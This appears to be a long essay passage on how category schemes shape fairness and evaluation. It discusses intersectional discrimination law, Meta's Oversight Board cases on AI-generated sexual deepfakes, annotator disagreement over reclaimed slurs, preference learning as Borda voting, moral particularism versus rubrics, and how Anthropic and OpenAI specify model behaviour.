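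Adding a category helps most if people can still use the evidence from the broader ones. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* (1983), which Crenshaw also discusses, a Black woman accused her employer of discriminating in promotions. The court wouldn't let her represent women in general, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not speak for white women. That left her with statistics on Black women only. The court calculated that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought the company to the expected number, and it refused to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Hughes won partly because the court insisted on the combined category, which another court had refused to recognize when it ruled for General Motors.

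A larger sample doesn't help with groups that the records can't identify. If the lender's files record only that each applicant belongs to the poor community, no calculation can identify the 20 good borrowers, and the lender that scores everyone at 26% is perfectly multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their method takes the data as given, including any unfairness in it. Kearns and colleagues' test has the same limit, since it defines groups by recorded protected traits. Medical images also have hidden groups when one diagnosis covers several subtypes that nobody labelled. A program can search combinations of recorded information, but people have to decide what to record and what to call the wrong they are looking for.

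### "Derogatory" or "non-consensual"

Meta has been in a dispute for more than two years over what to call one such wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, can order Meta to remove or restore a post but can only recommend changes to the rules. In July 2024 it decided two cases about AI-generated nude images, one resembling a public figure from India and the other an American. Both images broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which Meta kept in its policy on bullying and harassment. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the Board agreed that both should come down but asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", find a broader term than "photoshop", and move the rule to the policy on adult sexual exploitation.

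The word "derogatory" directs a moderator's attention to what an image expresses about the woman in it. The user who posted the American image told the Board that the aim was to entertain people, not to degrade anyone. Someone could say the same of any admiring fake, but it would be irrelevant because the woman never agreed to appear naked. Meta knew this, and told the Board that "derogatory" covered images sexualized in ways the target would probably not want, but ordinary users could not learn this from the word itself. "Non-consensual" puts mocking and admiring fakes in the same category and separates both from images the woman chose to share.

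Moving the rule would matter for similar reasons. Placing it under bullying suggests that the poster means to attack somebody, but research for the Oversight Board found that people also post sexual deepfakes to build an audience, earn money or send visitors to pornographic sites. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organization that helps victims get such images taken down, said it had never heard of the rule. It had been reporting the images as nudity or sexual exploitation, never as bullying.

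Meta pointed out that the badly named "derogatory" rule was easier to enforce than its rule on real intimate images. The rule on real images requires some sign that the person didn't consent, such as a vengeful caption or a press report of a leak. The "derogatory" rule doesn't, because Meta assumes that nobody wants to be the subject of these fakes. Covering fakes under the rule on real images could therefore have left more of them online. The Board's solution was to treat evidence that an image was AI-generated or manipulated as itself a sign of non-consent. It considered presuming that all such sexual imagery was non-consensual, but decided that this would remove too much legitimate content and that Meta's automated tools couldn't yet handle it.

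In October 2025 Meta adopted part of this by adding AI-generated images to its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery, and it considers the request to move the rule done. The Board disagrees, because Meta still doesn't treat AI generation as a sign that consent was missing. As of June 2026, Meta was still working on a replacement for the word "photoshop" and did not expect to change "derogatory".

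### The video that three rules missed

A case that the Board decided that month shows the consequences. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Instagram user posted an eight-second clip of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user reported it and told the Board that it was an AI-generated impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. Nobody at Meta looked at the reports until the Board took up the case. Meta's specialists then decided that the video broke no rule and restricted it to adults.

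None of the three relevant policies led Meta to remove the video, each for a different reason. Under the nudity policy, the video qualified only for an age limit. The rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" didn't apply because the woman was neither nearly nude nor in a sexually suggestive pose, as that policy defines them. The exploitation policy defines near nudity more widely, to include lingerie, so the video met that condition, but Meta had no sign that the woman objected. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself.

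If a woman used an AI tool to make a clip of herself and a stranger made an identical clip of her, most people would see a large moral difference between the two. Meta's criteria distinguish them only if the woman complains, the caption is vengeful, or Meta receives information from the police, the press or an organization that represents victims. A private person who has left the platform and whose images attract no press coverage is unlikely to provide any of this evidence.

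The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and made three new requests. It asked Meta to treat context as a sign of non-consent when it shows that a post is an AI-generated sexualized impersonation of a real person. Users should also be able to name friends or relatives who can report such posts for them, and reporting forms everywhere should list this kind of impersonation separately from "harassment" and "nudity". Meta had a special form with an option for deepfakes, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it.

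Meta complied with the removal order but not, so far, with the three requests. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on September 22, lists all three as "assessing feasibility". The company says it can't reliably check whether someone who reports on another person's behalf has permission. It also doubts that the new sign of non-consent would work in practice, and fears removing images that people share willingly, such as flattering AI pictures of themselves. This last objection was fair against the Board's 2024 proposal, which would have counted any AI generation as a sign of non-consent. It is weaker against the narrower 2026 proposal, because people who post pictures of themselves aren't impersonating anyone. Moderators would still have to work out who is in the picture and who posted it. The Board suggests that they look at captions, page titles and reports from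 friends, which will sometimes be enough.

Even the Board's category may be too coarse. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that the video involved two harms that need separate rules: sexual imagery without consent and the fabrication of someone's likeness without permission. A rule about sexualized images would probably not cover a fake video of a fully clothed woman with men, which experts told the Board can lead to ostracism or violence in some conservative communities.

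Another case soon confirmed this. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a news interview with a health campaigner, altered so that she appeared to announce an official health post and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't cover made-up conduct. The Board overruled Meta in September 2026. A company that had just written a category for sexualized impersonation would have needed another to cover this video.

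### Insulting a racist

People who agree that a scheme needs a category may still disagree about what goes in it. Suppose somebody answers a racist post by calling its author vermin. Some taxonomies of online abuse would class this reply as counterspeech, meaning speech that opposes hate, while others would class it as abuse because it contains the same kind of language as the post it attacks. A classifier trained on one taxonomy and tested on the other would be marked wrong on this reply even if it had correctly applied the taxonomy it was trained on. Annotators could avoid this conflict by recording separately whether a post opposes hate and whether it is itself hateful. A company moderating posts would still have to decide what to do with those that are both.

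It can also be hard to show that a new category is worth having. Counterspeech sometimes repeats a slur to condemn it, and a program that scores text for toxicity may penalize the person who quotes the slur as if they had used it. But when researchers studying Reddit in 2024 removed quotations and slurs from counterspeech, its measured toxicity hardly changed.

The distinction between quoting a slur and using one can be real even if it barely affects the average hostility score. If two replies in every hundred quote a slur, and removing the quotation lowers their scores from 0.9 to 0.1, the average over all hundred falls by only 0.016. Yet the distinction could determine whether a moderator deletes those two replies. A small change in the average is therefore a poor reason to leave a category out, though it is a decent reason to doubt that quotation explains most of the hostility in counterspeech.

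### Where to stop

The main objection to adding categories is that the list never ends, because every category has exceptions and each exception could become a category with exceptions of its own. Kearns and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which fairness to every conceivable group would require a perfect system, because the people an imperfect system gets wrong are themselves a group that it treats terribly. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* argues that it is unclear when to stop dividing, but also that nobody has given a sufficient moral reason for stopping at single traits. Longer lists are also harder for moderators to learn, as Kaplow's work on legal rules would predict.

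Supporters can reply that some omissions matter far more than others, and the variance measure gives a rough estimate of the difference. If a new category splits off a share p of a merged group, and people's average judgement differs by D between the two parts, the split recovers p(1 − p)D² of the variance. In the invented example of the slur, a perfect split between attacks and reclaimed uses would recover the whole 0.24. A category that covers 1% of the posts and shifts the average judgement by 0.2 would recover about 0.0004, roughly 600 times less. Designers could first add the categories that recover the most variance, and stop when the gains no longer justify the extra work.

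The ranking needs correcting for severity, because sexual deepfakes may be a tiny share of all videos and still ruin lives. It also assumes that each category's share stays constant, but training can make a rare kind of answer the usual one, as with the stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Neither correction requires an endless list of categories. The women who sued General Motors named only one combination of traits and offered evidence that the company had excluded people with it. A court could have heard their claim without deciding anything about any other combination.

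Crenshaw's 1989 article, however, argues that including Black women in an established structure can't solve the problem by itself, because what happens to them is more than racism and sexism added together, and the structure was based on other people's experience. Meta did something similar in 2025 when it added AI-generated images to a rule designed for leaks of real ones, but kept the requirement that somebody show the woman pictured had not consented.

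## The case for giving the people classified a say

Some critics would give a say in a category scheme to the people it sorts, or whose posts it removes. They think most schemes go wrong because whoever writes them decides whose distinctions count. Meta, for example, wrote its rule on leaked images and also decided what the new rule should cover when it extended the old one to AI-generated images. The critics argue that the same people can write a longer list and repeat an error in more detail, as Facebook did when it added age to its list but kept its test for subsets.

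The people classified could have a say by choosing the categories, writing the definitions, labelling the examples or reviewing the decisions. Labelling examples gives them the least influence, because they have to pick from options that somebody else wrote.

### What a race label records

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, rather than as a relation that depends on how institutions and other people treat that person and on who does the classifying. For example, US census interviewers decided which race to write down until 1960, when the census began asking people to choose for themselves. Someone's recorded race could therefore change even though nothing about the person had.

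Researchers who use race therefore have to *conceptualize* it, which means deciding what they mean by race and why it matters to their question, and *operationalize* it, which means deciding how to measure it. Hanna and colleagues list several possible measures: how people describe themselves in their own words, which box they tick on a form, what race others take them to be, what race they think others take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour. The box on the form may suit a study of disease rates, but what others perceive is usually more useful for a study of discrimination.

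The wrong measure of race can hide bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose loan officers approve 30% of the applicants who look Black to them and 60% of everyone else, a gap of 30 percentage points. Of 200 applicants, 100 look Black to the officers and 100 tick "Black" on the form, but only 80 people are in both groups. An auditor who uses the form finds that 36% of those who ticked "Black" got a loan, against 54% of the others, a gap of 18 points. The audit misses two fifths of the gap even though it checks for racial bias. Breaking down the form's racial categories by sex or age wouldn't necessarily reveal the rest, because the officers acted on how applicants looked to them, not on what they ticked.

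Researchers often don't know what their labels measure. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is probably the best-known study in the field. The analysis used race labels from a sheriff's office in Florida, and one of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had assigned them.

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to justify their categories, measure race in several ways if they can, and start from injustices as the affected groups see them. Starting there may lead researchers to ask different questions. Hanna and colleagues cite a review of predictive policing in 13 places. It found that programs in nine of them used data that police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem people can recognize even if the data doesn't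 record race.

### Using categories that are themselves unequal

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) point out a paradox in using race to make a system fair. American governments used racial categories to rank people. A 1790 law, for instance, allowed only free white immigrants to become citizens. "There is nothing fair about racial categories," they write. But a lender that ignores race will probably reproduce the inequality, because segregation has shaped the data it learns from, while one that uses race to correct its decisions treats the categories as natural and helps keep them in use. Civil rights law has the same problem, since the officials who enforce it count people under the categories that segregation relied on.

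One proposal is to look for segregation directly. A program would use data on where people live, whom they know, and their appearance, class and ancestry to group people whom society has kept apart from others. Developers would then apply fairness rules to those groups without asking anyone's race. The groups could change as patterns of segregation changed, and developers wouldn't impose American categories on other countries.

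Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but doubt the proposed solution. People still sort each other by race, so a substitute for racial categories may miss how people are treated, and users would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway. Groups based on housing may also be of little use for studying courts or schools. The program's designers would choose which data it examined, so the people in the groups would have no more say than before.

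### Three hundred posts containing slurs

Content moderation offers a more direct test, because researchers can ask members of the affected groups to label the posts. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. Six Black annotators labelled the n-word posts, six LGBTQIA+ annotators the f-word posts and nine women the b-word posts. Some annotators skipped questions, but every post had at least five annotators, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which later used the corpus to audit moderation models.

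Each annotator answered up to seven questions about a post. Assuming the author belonged to the group, did the slur express pride, camaraderie or neither? Was it derogatory? Whom did it target? In what context did it appear, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself? Was there a second context? Should a moderation model report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group? Should it report the post if the author did not?

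The annotators agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, did not exceed 0.33 on any question for any of the slurs, although researchers usually want about 0.8. On the question about pride and camaraderie, alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18. All the annotators gave the same answer to that question on only 3% to 7% of posts, and the answer was nearly always "neither".

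Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design. The researchers gave the annotators no training and asked them to answer from their own experience. This descriptive method also produced little agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The annotators also saw each text without its author, thread or pictures. One post said that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

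The annotators' answers did move in the same direction when the supposed author changed. The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, an automated tool that many platforms used and that is now being retired. Perspective scores each text by how likely it is to be an attack on someone's identity. In the table, "gap" is the average difference between this score and the share of annotators who would report the post.

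| Slur | Would report if author is in the group | Would report if author is outside it | Perspective's gap, author in the group | Perspective's gap, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective can't tell who wrote a post, so it gives the same score whoever the author is. For posts containing the n-word, its scores were close to what Black annotators wanted when the author was an outsider, but far from what they wanted when the author was Black. It scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes, because the British slang word for a cigarette is also a slur. The figures don't show how often platforms make such mistakes, because the researchers chose posts that another classifier had rated as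 either highly toxic or not toxic.

### Turning many answers into one label

Developers usually turn annotators' answers into a single label by majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. A developer who worries about missing attacks could instead label a post hateful if even one annotator would report it, while one who worries about silencing people could require every annotator to agree.

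The rule for turning annotators' votes into labels can greatly affect how well aligned a tool appears. For n-word posts by supposedly Black authors, Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective's output and the annotators' labels. It was 0.74 when a majority decided each label and 0.27 when one vote was enough, though the tool and the annotators' answers were the same in both calculations. A company could make its tool look much better aligned with Black users by counting their votes differently.

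Developers can instead keep every label, as the IYKYK corpus does, and train a model to predict what share of annotators would report a post. The platform must still choose a rule later for which posts to remove, but outsiders can then see that choice and argue about it. This is difficult if the developers discarded the minority's answers before training.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept every answer in a study of chatbot replies. For each of 107 prompts, three of 20 Malaysian participants judged each of three replies as acceptable or not. A majority accepted at least two replies on 85 prompts, so a method that keeps only the most popular reply would discard at least one that the majority accepted. One of the three replies was the most popular on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73. More than one answer can be reasonable even on a question of fact.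 For example, Malaysians can date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when the larger federation of Malaysia was formed.

Developers can also model annotators separately and then choose whose predicted judgement to follow. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few common patterns of preference and can then represent a new annotator as a mixture of them after very few comparisons. The developers pick a voting rule to combine the results.

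The composition of the panel can then decide the outcome. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 annotators belong to the group a slur targets. Eight of those 10 would keep up a post containing the slur, and so would 27 of the other 90. That is only 35% of all annotators, so a majority vote removes the post. If the platform gives the two groups equal weight, support for keeping the post rises to 55% and it stays up. Statistical methods can't determine which weighting is right, because that depends on whether belonging to the targeted group gives people knowledge or a stake that should count for more.

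### How preference learning counts votes

Developers also combine people's judgements when they train a model on preferences without any written categories. Annotators compare two answers at a time, and a scoring model learns to give each answer a single number. The usual method assumes that an answer with score u(a) beats one with score u(b) with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

and it looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely.

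*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects those choices but that the scoring model doesn't receive. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context. If two groups of annotators want different things, the model has no feature that separates them, so it must somehow merge their judgements.

They prove that it merges them by *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the scores fit the data best, the average win rate they predict for each answer equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted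 win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their real win rates.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers a, b, c and 45% rank them b, c, a. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A majority prefers a to b, and a majority also prefers a to c. But everybody prefers b to c, so b gets the highest score, and training will push the model towards b.

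This result isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranks b last, while 45% of the annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring compromises that no subgroup strongly objects to, though its critics say it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

The influence of c, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If the developers leave c out, a wins by 55% to 45%. It also wins if c makes up less than a tenth of the answers being compared and a and b share the rest equally. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out more generally that the outcome depends on which comparisons the dataset happens to contain. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so such accidents are likely.

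Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 55% who want *a* say they prefer *c* to *b*, *b*'s average falls to 0.45 and *a* wins. Organized groups could exploit this if a company invited them to take part.

Minorities with a lot at stake may fare badly under this method. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants is then worth 3.2 points per user on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, because the comparisons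 record which answer people prefer but not by how much.

### The 2023 experiment and later work

To study the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators had compared half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A scoring model trained on all the data had no information about which instruction the annotators had followed. The researchers tested three scoring models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

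The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked the answers by the bottom of the range. An answer ranked low if either kind of annotator was likely to reject it. The best version ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested scoring models, not chatbots trained with them, and the jailbreaks date from 2023.

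Since then, researchers have treated the voting rule as something developers can choose. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, so a would win in the example above. The developers may have thought they were only cleaning the data. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training methods that correspond to different voting rules and works out which fairness conditions each one meets. Another approach, Nash learning, would also choose a. It drops the single score and looks for a model whose answers hold up best against those of any rival model.

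The Borda result has exceptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that preference learning does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Real scoring models also can't score each answer independently, because they compute all the scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Better data would help in some cases. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly split, but under certain conditions two comparisons per annotator can.

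### Error and prejudice

Critics of this view can point out that annotators also disagree because they are careless, lack context or are prejudiced, so a developer who keeps every label also keeps the resulting errors and prejudices. In the IYKYK study, no annotator judged the same post twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves.

Chua and colleagues' main figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. They found that 79% of prompts had two or more replies with majority support. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were applying different but sensible standards. Chua and colleagues say that an acceptance score can't show whether an unpopular reply is valid.

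Prejudice is harder to detect than carelessness because it can be consistent. An annotator who finds a dialect threatening may give the same answer every time, so repeated ratings won't expose the prejudice. Giving extra weight to strong feelings would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

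Supporters can reply that giving people a say doesn't give them a veto, because evaluators can discount a judgement if the reason behind it fails the test of swapping identities. But if the company alone assesses those reasons, the people classified have gained less than they might think.

### Communities that disagree within themselves

A company can't simply adopt a community's view if its members don't share one. The IYKYK study supports this objection, and Chance and colleagues conclude that labels from group members aren't enough to set a reliable standard. One interviewee, a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who aren't trans. The study had treated all LGBTQIA+ people as insiders for that word. Although the researchers belong to communities that have reclaimed these slurs, their category merged people whom this interviewee would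 separate.

The participants were also not a representative sample of each community, and the researchers say they did not seek one. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, partly because they wanted people who already understood the field, and 21 people finished the task. A company that consulted the same networks might hear little from people who use these words every day and have never thought about content moderation.

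People who disagree about individual posts may still agree about what an evaluation should take into account. For all three slurs, the annotators would report fewer posts if the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A tool that processes only the text can't act on that difference, whichever voting rule its developers use. The annotators were responding to a question from the researchers, but their answers show that the difference matters to them.

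This doesn't mean platforms should record who belongs to which group. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting users' identities to improve moderation, because doing so would support surveillance. A platform could let users who appeal explain how they meant a word, but by then it has usually taken the post down.

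## The case for judgement without a fixed list

Annotators in the IYKYK study treated the same slur as a strong reason to remove one post and a much weaker reason to remove another, depending on who had written it. Some philosophers think that how much a morally important feature matters generally depends on the case in this way. If they are right, no one can write a finite list of features that settles moral questions, and evaluators should judge each case as a whole.

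Philosophers call this view *moral particularism* and its opponents *generalists*. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, accepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism* that there may be some moral principles. But he denies that moral thinking depends on them, and thinks a good moral judge needs far more than a set of principles and the skill to apply them.

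### Features that can count either way

Dancy's central claim is *holism about reasons*. A feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another and count against the act in a third. Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The red appearance then gives no support at all to "it is red", so the usual reason is absent rather than outweighed.

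Reasons for action seem to work the same way. If something is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but a protester may do it partly because it is illegal. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a course handout on Dancy's work, gives more examples. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. A promise gives you no reason to keep it if someone forced you to make it.

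In Dancy's terms, a promise is a reason to do what you promised, and your having made it freely is an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to be a reason. An *intensifier* makes a reason stronger. For example, you may have a stronger reason to help someone in trouble if nobody else is around.

### Why constant weights fail

A rubric that adds up weighted criteria assumes that each feature contributes the same amount in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an everyday counterexample: the humor in a remark can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or neither. Suppose people rate a joke in a chatbot's reply as follows (the numbers are invented).

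| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| User is not grieving | 0 | +1 |
| User is grieving | 0 | −1 |

Let h be 1 if the reply contains a joke and g be 1 if the user is grieving, with each 0 otherwise. A weighted sum has the form c + w₁h + w₂g, so adding a joke changes the score by w₁ for every user. People want a joke to raise the score by 1 when the user isn't grieving and lower it by 1 when the user is, and no value of w₁ does both. The rubric records whether the user is grieving, so it doesn't merge the two cases, but the sum still treats a joke the same way in both. If 90% of users are not grieving and the designer sets w₁ to the joke's average effect, w₁ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so training on this score rewards joking with grieving users.

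The designer can fix this by adding an *interaction term*, which multiplies features together. The score h − 2hg matches the table exactly. But the designer has to know that grief makes the joke unwelcome. If a grieving user has just told a funny story about the uncle who died, a joke may be welcome again, and the score then needs a product of three features. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and more than a million products of two or more features. A program could estimate the weights from people's judgements of whole cases, but it would need enough examples of the combinations that matter, and it couldn't use a feature that nobody recorded.

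The handout suggests the task may be smaller than this. It is hard to think of more than three or four enablers and similar conditions for any one of Dancy's examples. If real cases are like that, a few interaction terms would cover much of what is needed. But the conditions that occur to a philosopher considering a one-sentence example are a poor guide to what designers will miss in real conversations.

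Designers can also keep a constant weight by rewording the criterion as "any joke suits the user's mood". This works because it leaves the difficult part to whoever applies the criterion. The rubric still has a fixed list, but applying one of its items requires something close to a judgement of the whole case.

### McDowell's argument that nobody can write the code

Dancy's examples don't settle whether a clever enough designer could write down every interaction. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that nobody could.

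McDowell argues that a kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. But it is sometimes right to upset people, for instance when somebody else's rights matter more than their feelings, and a person who couldn't recognize those occasions wouldn't be fully kind. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness. By the same reasoning, each virtue requires all the others, so a good person has a single ability to see what a situation demands.

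McDowell argues that this ability doesn't consist of knowing rules, even rules we can't state. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalizations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However carefully you turned your moral outlook into a code, you would eventually meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even if your views hadn't changed.

McDowell argues that a person who follows no statable rule can still be consistent, and need not be merely reacting to each case. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is supposed to keep adding 2 writes the right numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing the pupil wrote or said earlier ruled this out. According to McDowell, people who learn to add 2 continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and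 no inner mechanism guarantees it. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement can depend on it and still be rational.

McDowell also thinks that nobody can rank moral concerns in advance for every predicament. If a friend is in trouble on the night of a party, a good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and misses the party. Some considerations also stop counting altogether, rather than being outweighed. When a situation calls for courage, the danger gives a courageous person no reason at all to run away. A rubric with constant weights ranks concerns in advance and counts every concern in every case.

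Wittgenstein's example supports the claim that judgement without a formula can be rational, but it doesn't show that morality has no formula. For that, McDowell relies largely on readers finding the idea of a complete moral code implausible. He also appeals to common human nature and a shared way of life to explain how pupils can learn from a few examples. A judge model learns differently, so even someone who accepts his argument needs separate evidence before trusting the model's judgement of whole cases.

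### Replies from generalists

Generalists doubt that every feature of an act can count for it in one case and against it in another. In W. D. Ross's classic generalist theory, published in 1930, the fact that an act would break a promise or harm someone always counts against it, even when something else matters more. Some of Dancy's examples also look less puzzling when the reason is stated in full. Perhaps your reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, which isn't true if you borrowed it from a thief.

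Other generalists say that the virtues always count in an act's favour. Dancy replies that it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to do it. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) discusses one intermediate position, "weak particularism", on which some considerations vary in whether they favour an act and others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, Rebecca Stangl's view that virtues can count for or against an act, while vices always count against it.

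This dispute affects which criteria in a rubric can safely carry a fixed weight. If Stangl is right, deducting points for cruelty is safer than awarding them for mercy. But cruelty may be much worse in some answers than in others, so a fixed deduction can still be too large or too small.

Another objection is that people who judge case by case are hard to predict and therefore harder to cooperate with. According to a review of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is easier to work out what follows from a set of principles than from a set of particularist reasons. Dancy thinks that people can judge each case on its merits and still be predictable. Generalists have this problem too, because their principles become less predictable the more exceptions and appeals to judgement they include.

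Generalists also worry about trust, because people are prone to *special pleading*, in which they sincerely conclude that their own case is an exception. A principle they adopted before they had anything at stake may restrain them. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, but generalists consider this unrealistic given human nature. Particularists reply that principles also distort judgement, because people force complicated situations into familiar categories.

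Special pleading is a serious problem for evaluation. A company that wants to release a model and judges its answers without a list can find a reason to excuse each failure, and outsiders have no criterion to cite against it. Schauer defends rules because of a similar worry about officials.

Generalists also point out that a principle can include its own exceptions. "Keep your promises" might become "keep the promises you made freely, unless what you promised is immoral". Holism therefore doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can state when a feature counts. Kant arguably held a view of this kind, on which making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the happiness is consistent with the moral law. Dancy objects that the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

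The philosopher Richard Holton avoids listing exceptions by adding a general clause. On his account, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides the one against lying. Listed exceptions are useful in a rubric because they serve as interaction terms. Holton's clause is less useful because a judge model can apply it only if the model can already identify what else matters.

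Other parts of the debate make no difference to evaluators. The encyclopedia distinguishes *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from *guides*, such as rubrics, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Dancy insists that making a promise freely is a condition for having a reason to keep it, not part of the reason. That matters to a theory of standards, but evaluators using a rubric can give the same score either way. They can also ignore the argument in Berker (2007), *Particular Reasons*, that particularists are left without a coherent notion of a reason for action.

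Someone could agree with Dancy about standards and still prefer a short list as a guide because a list is harder to abuse. Someone else could believe that a single principle, such as maximizing happiness, explains all of morality and still find it useless for scoring, because nobody can trace all the consequences of each answer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

AI developers face a similar choice when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude through training. The previous constitution was basically a list of principles, according to The Decoder. Anthropic came to think that models need to understand why certain behaviour matters. It argues that they must apply broad principles, and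 not just follow specific rules mechanically, to show good judgement in new situations.

This resembles McDowell's account of moral teaching, in which a pupil sees a few examples, hears some explanation of why they are right, and then judges new cases. But it is also partly a prediction about training, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes as a hope that a model able to understand reasons will generalize better than one trained to follow rules.

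Anthropic sets some absolute prohibitions, which it calls "hard constraints". Schauer's comparison of errors supports having some rules like these, because when one mistaken exception could be catastrophic, a rule that is occasionally too strict does less harm. Outside these constraints, Claude is supposed to weigh various considerations. Yuval Shany (2026), a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, asks what could go wrong in surveillance or armed conflict when Claude's constitution doesn't explicitly name human rights. Even a document that favours judgement directs attention to some considerations and may omit others.

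OpenAI puts more emphasis on explicit instructions. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes so much down. A public text lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended, and argue for a change. It gives OpenAI's teams a shared vocabulary and evaluators a list of behaviour to test. Specific guidance also makes a model more predictable when it doesn't know the user's full situation, which is most of the time.

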